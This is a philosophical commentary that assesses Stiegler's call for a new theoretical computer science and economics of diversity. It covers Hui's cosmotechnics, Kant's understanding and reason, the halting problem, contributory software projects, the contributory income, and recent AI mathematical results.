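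Stiegler's reply weakens any claim that cosmology comes before technics. Confucians could hand down their view of the cosmos only through vessels, rites and books, and Stiegler would count the vessels and books as tertiary retentions. But he would still have to explain the cosmology's content. The same bronze vessel can be used in many rites, so the fact that a belief needs an object doesn't show that the object determined the belief.

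The Dutch philosopher Pieter Lemmens reads Hui's work as a critical synthesis of Heidegger and Stiegler, which helps show where Hui and Stiegler disagree. Martin Heidegger held that modern technology rests on a way of understanding the world that began with the Greeks, and that people cannot overcome it by improving their machines. Stiegler reversed this by explaining Greek philosophy itself partly by alphabetic writing. On Lemmens's reading, Hui agrees with Heidegger that some prior understanding guides technics, but replaces the one Greek origin with many cosmologies. Hui also agrees with Stiegler that any such understanding depends on technical objects. Lemmens concludes that technodiversity is first of all a diversity of thought. He is a sympathetic reader who has written with Hui, and Hui thanks him in the preface to *Machine and Sovereignty* for comments on several chapters.

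This kind of synthesis may only restate the antinomy. In *Cosmotechnics from an anthropotechnological perspective*, Pavanini sees a potential tension between Hui's aims of treating technics as universal among humans and stressing how much it differs between cultures. If cosmology and technics shape each other, neither side of the antinomy is entirely right, and historians would have to work out case by case how much each contributed.

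Hui's later writings bring him closer to Stiegler. In *For a Planetary Thinking*, Hui (2020) describes biodiversity, noodiversity and technodiversity as mutually dependent, but says that technodiversity conditions the other two, which reverses Lemmens's order. Stiegler had already connected the three in March 2020, when he called for a noodiversity that would also be a technodiversity and could cultivate biodiversity. But they don't mean quite the same thing by noodiversity. Hui means knowledge that comes from particular places, including their cosmologies, customs and values, while Stiegler wants to cultivate diversity "in each citizen". When the villages of weavers and basket makers exchange crafts, diversity may shrink in Hui's sense while it grows in Stiegler's. Hui would not simply forbid the exchange, because he wants people to create new diversity as well as preserve what exists.

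*Machine and Sovereignty* comes closest to a published reply, although Hui does not cite Stiegler's essay in the relevant chapter. He now says that he sees no disagreement with Leroi-Gourhan. He also adopts the idea of a counter-tendency and specifies it. The technical tendency universalizes, while technical facts form a second tendency that particularizes. This makes local religion and taste active forces in technical evolution. But for Leroi-Gourhan a technical fact is a result, such as a spoon, and a result is not in itself a force. The force behind the spoon would be the traditions of the group that made it, which Leroi-Gourhan had already included in the interior milieu. Little therefore remains of Hui's 2016 objection, even though he restates the antinomy in the same chapter.

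Hui raises a difficulty that Stiegler's reply leaves out. A country that develops its own kind of technology may lose a war to a neighbour with better weapons, as the Chinese reformers knew. Hui answers that if everyone reasons this way, the only future we can imagine is self-destruction, and that people must be able to renounce certain technologies and military aggression. This is a reason for all states to disarm together, but not for any one of them to disarm first. In *Yuk Hui, ‘Machine and Sovereignty’*, a review of the book, Tan finds that problems of sovereignty persist in Hui's approach.

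## What would the new theoretical computer science and economics be?

Stiegler gives only part of an answer. He holds back his central argument in Part One and refers readers to *The Neganthropocene* for some of the analysis behind it. He does say that he wants the new science to take the need for diversity "functionally into account" and to serve an economy of negentropy. He also wants it to centre on the difference between understanding and reason, which he thinks no calculation can remove. He calls this difference *différance*, Jacques Derrida's word for differing that is also deferring.

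The word "functionally" suggests that diversity should be part of how a program works, so that regulators don't have to add it afterwards. Computer scientists already have methods of this kind. In 1998 Jaime Carbonell and Jade Goldstein proposed a way to rank search results in which the program repeatedly picks the item with the highest score:

score = λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × similarity to the closest item already picked

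Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much relevance counts. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the list opens with a video on silk weaving. Another silk video, with relevance 0.8 and similarity 0.9, scores −0.05. A video on basketry, with relevance 0.5 and similarity 0.1, scores 0.2 and comes next. This takes diversity functionally into account, but it would hardly satisfy Stiegler, because the program chooses among videos that already exist, and only after someone has reduced their differences to a number.

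### Understanding and reason

Stiegler takes the terms "understanding" and "reason" from Immanuel Kant. In his version, the understanding divides material into separate elements and applies rules to them. Machines can take over this work because grammatization has already made the elements discrete. Reason brings elements together in a judgement and decides. For example, a bank's software can break an applicant's life down into income, age and missed payments, and calculate the risk of default. But it takes judgement to decide whether to lend to a weaver who wants to open a school but has poor figures. If the bank simply lends to everyone below a certain risk, the understanding has taken over the work of reason. Stiegler calls this a "hypertrophy" of the understanding and a regression of reason. Daniel Ross, in his introduction to the second part by Stiegler, describes a downward spiral in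 which people lose knowledge as they delegate decisions to computers, and then delegate more.

Stiegler does not object to calculation itself. In an essay for the arts biennial Biennale Warszawa, Michał Krzykawski explains that the two faculties always work together and that the task is to find out how they do so in a digital setting. He follows Stiegler in calling reason "impure" because it depends on techniques. Kant thought that the imagination links concepts to perceptions through "schemas" in the mind, but Stiegler argues that artefacts supply these schemas. For instance, a weaver who has learned from squared pattern paper may come to see any picture as a grid of threads. In the twentieth century, cinema supplied schemas on an industrial scale, so Stiegler treats the question of who organizes the imagination as an economic one.

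Kant, however, held that the understanding also synthesizes, and that it can take apart only what it has first put together. So Stiegler can't rely on Kant for the idea that whatever a machine takes over is merely analytical, and he needs a separate reason why judgement cannot be computed. Ross's reason is that each judgement is "singular", a process that belongs to its own circumstances. But a computation can also respond to new circumstances, as a chess program does when it reaches a position that has never occurred before.

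### Cognitivism, Turing machines and the halting problem

The theory Stiegler most opposes is cognitivism, the view that thinking is information processing. Krzykawski distinguishes a version that models the mind on a computer from one that models it on a neural network. He objects that both rely on a vague notion of information, taken partly from Shannon, who set meaning aside because engineers can transmit a signal without knowing what it means. Krzykawski holds that people always produce knowledge together, by interpreting information and changing it.

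Stiegler adds that thinking depends on memory outside the brain, but a cognitivist could agree. Halpin (2021), in *The Philosophical and Technical Legacy of Bernard Stiegler*, recalls that his doctoral supervisor, the philosopher Andy Clark, reached the same conclusion from the opposite philosophical tradition. Clark holds that a notebook can be part of a person's mind. Even so, a brain with a notebook might still be a computing system. The mathematician Giuseppe Longo objects instead that deep learning constructs invariants, features that stay the same across many examples, whereas animals recognize almost nothing but caricatures. An animal that meets another cares about its posture, its aggression or its smile. This is a good reason to doubt that machines and animals recognize things in the same way, but it doesn't limit what machines can achieve in their own way.

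Stiegler also says that cognitivists wrongly define the computer as a Turing machine. In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a finite table of rules. Theorists use it to establish what any machine could compute with unlimited time and memory. Stiegler objects that a smartphone is a cell in a network, which collects data about people and returns the results to them far faster than their nervous systems work. He is right that Turing's device has no users, but theorists have long had other models for machines that interact. From the late 1970s, for example, Robin Milner developed calculi for processes that exchange messages while they run. These models leave out how the exchange changes the people involved, which could be the subject of a new theory.

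Stiegler's "incalculable" may remind readers of the limits that mathematicians have already proved. The best known concerns the halting problem: no program can always work out whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever stop. Suppose such a program, H, did exist. A programmer could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when it is given its own text. D then runs for ever if H's answer is yes, and stops if the answer is no. When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts. H is wrong about D whichever answer it gives, so H cannot exist.

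More theorems like the undecidability of the halting problem would not give Stiegler the science he asks for. Every question in the halting problem has a correct answer, yes or no, even though no single program can get all of them right. But when a town decides whether to keep its weaving school, there may be no correct answer until people settle what they want from the school. The theorem also holds whatever a society does, whereas Stiegler fears that people could stop making incalculable decisions. Nor does it give people an advantage over computers, since nobody has shown that a human can solve the halting problem either.

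### Contributory research and its software

Ross says that in Part Two, noodiversity depends on overcoming reliance on a "computational mono-machine". Part Two also refers to the Greek distinction between *noesis*, or thought, and *mētis*, the cunning a hunter or sailor uses to get the better of a situation. A trading program that exploits a rival's millisecond delay has something like mētis, but asking whether anyone should trade at that speed would require noesis. Stiegler wants to foster noesis through "contributory research", carried out in many social experiments. Bishop quotes him calling its results "social-self-sculpture", after the German artist Joseph Beuys, who thought that everyone could help to shape society as an artist shapes material. Ross stresses that Stiegler offered no specific plan, only a reorganization of computing and economics around diversity.

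This moves the project from the theory of computation towards software design, where most of Stiegler's successors have worked. The philosopher Anne Alombert has developed his idea of a "hermeneutic web", a web for interpretation. Alombert (2023), in *De l’« ère post-média » à l’« ère post-vérité », et au-delà ?*, describes it as a set of design principles and says that no such system exists yet. She contrasts writing with television. People who learn to read also learn to write, and they can reread an argument to check it or write a reply. Television viewers in the broadcast era could neither replay a programme nor make one. Digital media could restore both abilities, but the dominant platforms rank people by likes and followers, which encourages imitation. Alombert wants platforms on which groups annotate texts and videos, compare their interpretations and argue by rules they have chosen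 and published themselves.

Stiegler's institute at the Centre Pompidou in Paris, the Institut de recherche et d'innovation, had already built some of this. Its program Ligne de temps lets viewers attach comments to particular passages of a video, compares their annotations, and brings together people who work on the same passages. Alombert says that YouTube's users, by contrast, can comment on a video but cannot annotate or index it as it runs. This slightly overstates the difference, because a YouTube comment can link to a given minute. According to Halpin, who was a postdoctoral researcher under Stiegler, students used Ligne de temps for hundreds of hours of seminars. Another program, Polemic Tweet, let audiences at the institute's conferences mark their tweets in red for disagreement, green for agreement, blue for a question and yellow for a reference to something said earlier.

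The most ambitious project was a social network that Halpin designed with Yuk Hui. It had profile pages only for groups, which could share messages and files with other groups. Halpin and Lovink (2022), in *Another Social Network is Possible!*, find a precedent in Indymedia, a network of activist news sites. Indymedia's status updates formed a collective timeline for supporting protests instead of a stream about one person. Few people outside Stiegler's circle used Halpin and Hui's network, though Halpin says it influenced later work on a standard for encrypted group messaging, which he expected Facebook and Google to adopt.

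These programs are evidence that a philosophical idea can change what software encourages people to do, but they run on ordinary computers and use existing protocols, so they don't support the case for a new theoretical computer science. Samuel Huron, who worked at the institute at the same time, writes in a commentary on Halpin's paper that he often felt a gap between Stiegler's concepts and the code, and wondered whether a particular implementation still respected the concept. A theory could help by giving programmers a test, for example a property that every "contributory" system must have and that a platform such as Facebook lacks. Alombert's principles come closest to such a test, because an observer could check whether users can change and publish the rules of a debate.

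Alombert, Krzykawski and Ross took part in a workshop at Biennale Warszawa that discussed what artificial intelligence would look like with different theoretical models. In the issue of *Theory, Culture & Society* that contains Part Two, Andrea Angelini and Longo discuss artificial, animal and scientific intelligence. According to Bishop, they argue that new scientific ideas necessarily begin as minority positions, and that citation counts and standard measures of excellence make such positions harder to hold. On this argument, universities and funding bodies could act on Stiegler's call without new mathematics by changing how they judge research.

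### An economy of contribution

Stiegler's proposal for economics was more definite. He distinguished work, in which people develop and use knowledge, from employment, in which they are paid to carry out a function. He expected automation to eliminate much employment and wanted society to use the time this saved for work. His model was the French scheme for *intermittents du spectacle*, performers and technicians who have many short engagements. Those who work 507 hours within twelve months qualify for benefits between jobs, when they can rehearse or learn. Stiegler wanted to extend the principle to other kinds of work through a "contributory income". Halpin explains that, unlike a universal basic income, it would go only to people who had contributed a certain amount of work to society.

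Such a scheme has to define what counts as a contribution. The rule for performers is easy to administer because it counts paid hours, but it does not distinguish an actor who develops a new way of playing a part from one who repeats an old one. If officials assess the knowledge itself, they need either a measure, which brings calculation back in, or a committee, which may favour what it already recognizes. Stiegler could accept some calculation, as long as people could debate and change the rule.

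The trial took place in Plaine Commune, a group of towns north of Paris with many poor neighbourhoods. Residents, professionals and researchers were to investigate local problems together and develop activities that might later earn an income. In one workshop, parents and staff at a mother-and-child clinic in Saint-Denis worked with researchers to study how screens affect small children. This is an example of contributory research, because the parents helped investigate a problem in their own lives. Halpin describes the project's aims but gives no results for incomes, jobs or skills. Testing the economic idea would require these figures, ideally with a comparison to similar towns that had no programme.

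In the same issue as Part Two, Ross and Krzykawski look for the economic principles behind such experiments. Ross starts from the gift, as the French anthropologist Marcel Mauss understood it. A gift obliges the receiver to give something back, but nobody fixes in advance what or when, which leaves room for judgement. A gift can also humiliate people or bind them to a patron, so it too is a pharmakon. In Bishop's account, Ross argues that economists and computer scientists of the 1940s helped replace this open exchange with a market in information. Ross hopes that attention to the gift could help people revalue what an economy is for.

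Krzykawski wants schools, courts and similar institutions to slow the global flow of capital where it damages local knowledge, and to treat the entropy caused by the economy as a central problem. He calls them "neganthropic institutions" and develops the idea from Hayek's "isonomy", or equality before the law. His proposal is easier to picture than an economy of gifts, because many institutions already have the power to delay a transaction. But delay also protects bad practices, as when a guild keeps out newcomers, so an institution would need a way to tell which local knowledge deserves protection.

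### Can a computation produce something new?

The project's most testable claim is in Krzykawski's essay for Biennale Warszawa, where he writes that machines using deep learning are "purely analytical and computational" and therefore do not think, because only thinking lets something new emerge. Mathematics is a good place to test this, since a new result there is either correct or not.

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that the largest possible count grows barely faster than n. For any ε above zero, it should stay below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. The model found a fixed ε for which arrangements with more pairs than this exist for arbitrarily large n. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated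 reasoning...* that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. By July another AI model, Fable, had helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. Terence Tao (July 2026) noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample is extremely quick to check and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

These results refute the claim that computation can only repeat or reinforce what is already there. They also weaken Stiegler's link between calculation and the probable, because a system can use probabilities to propose many steps, including unlikely ones, and keep those that pass a check.

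Krzykawski could reply that he means novelty in the biological sense, where a new structure such as an organ changes what an organism can do. An arrangement of points would not be new in this strong sense, because it was always one of the possible arrangements. Neither would any proof in a formal system, since a computer could in principle list them all. But that includes the proofs human mathematicians find, so if Krzykawski counts their work as thinking, he needs another reason to exclude the machine's.

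These results don't answer Stiegler's question about ends, which includes whether programs should serve advertisers or a group of students. Erdős had chosen his problem eighty years earlier, and a solution to it can't tell us which problems deserve people's time.

It is also unclear whether methods will stay diverse. Mathematicians who all rely on a few companies' models might come to try the same approaches, much as different models gave similar answers in the study by Jiang and colleagues. They might also lose knowledge, in Stiegler's sense, unless they study the machines' proofs and learn to use the methods themselves.

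The philosopher Gerald Moore, of Durham University, objects that Stiegler is himself too certain. Part One supports this objection in places. Stiegler writes that we "feel and see" a systematic elimination of diversity, and in the same paragraph that nobody has yet developed the knowledge needed to understand it. Without that knowledge, he can't be sure how far the elimination has gone or that calculation is its main cause. He allows that something "utterly improbable" might interrupt the process, but he treats the process itself as an established fact.
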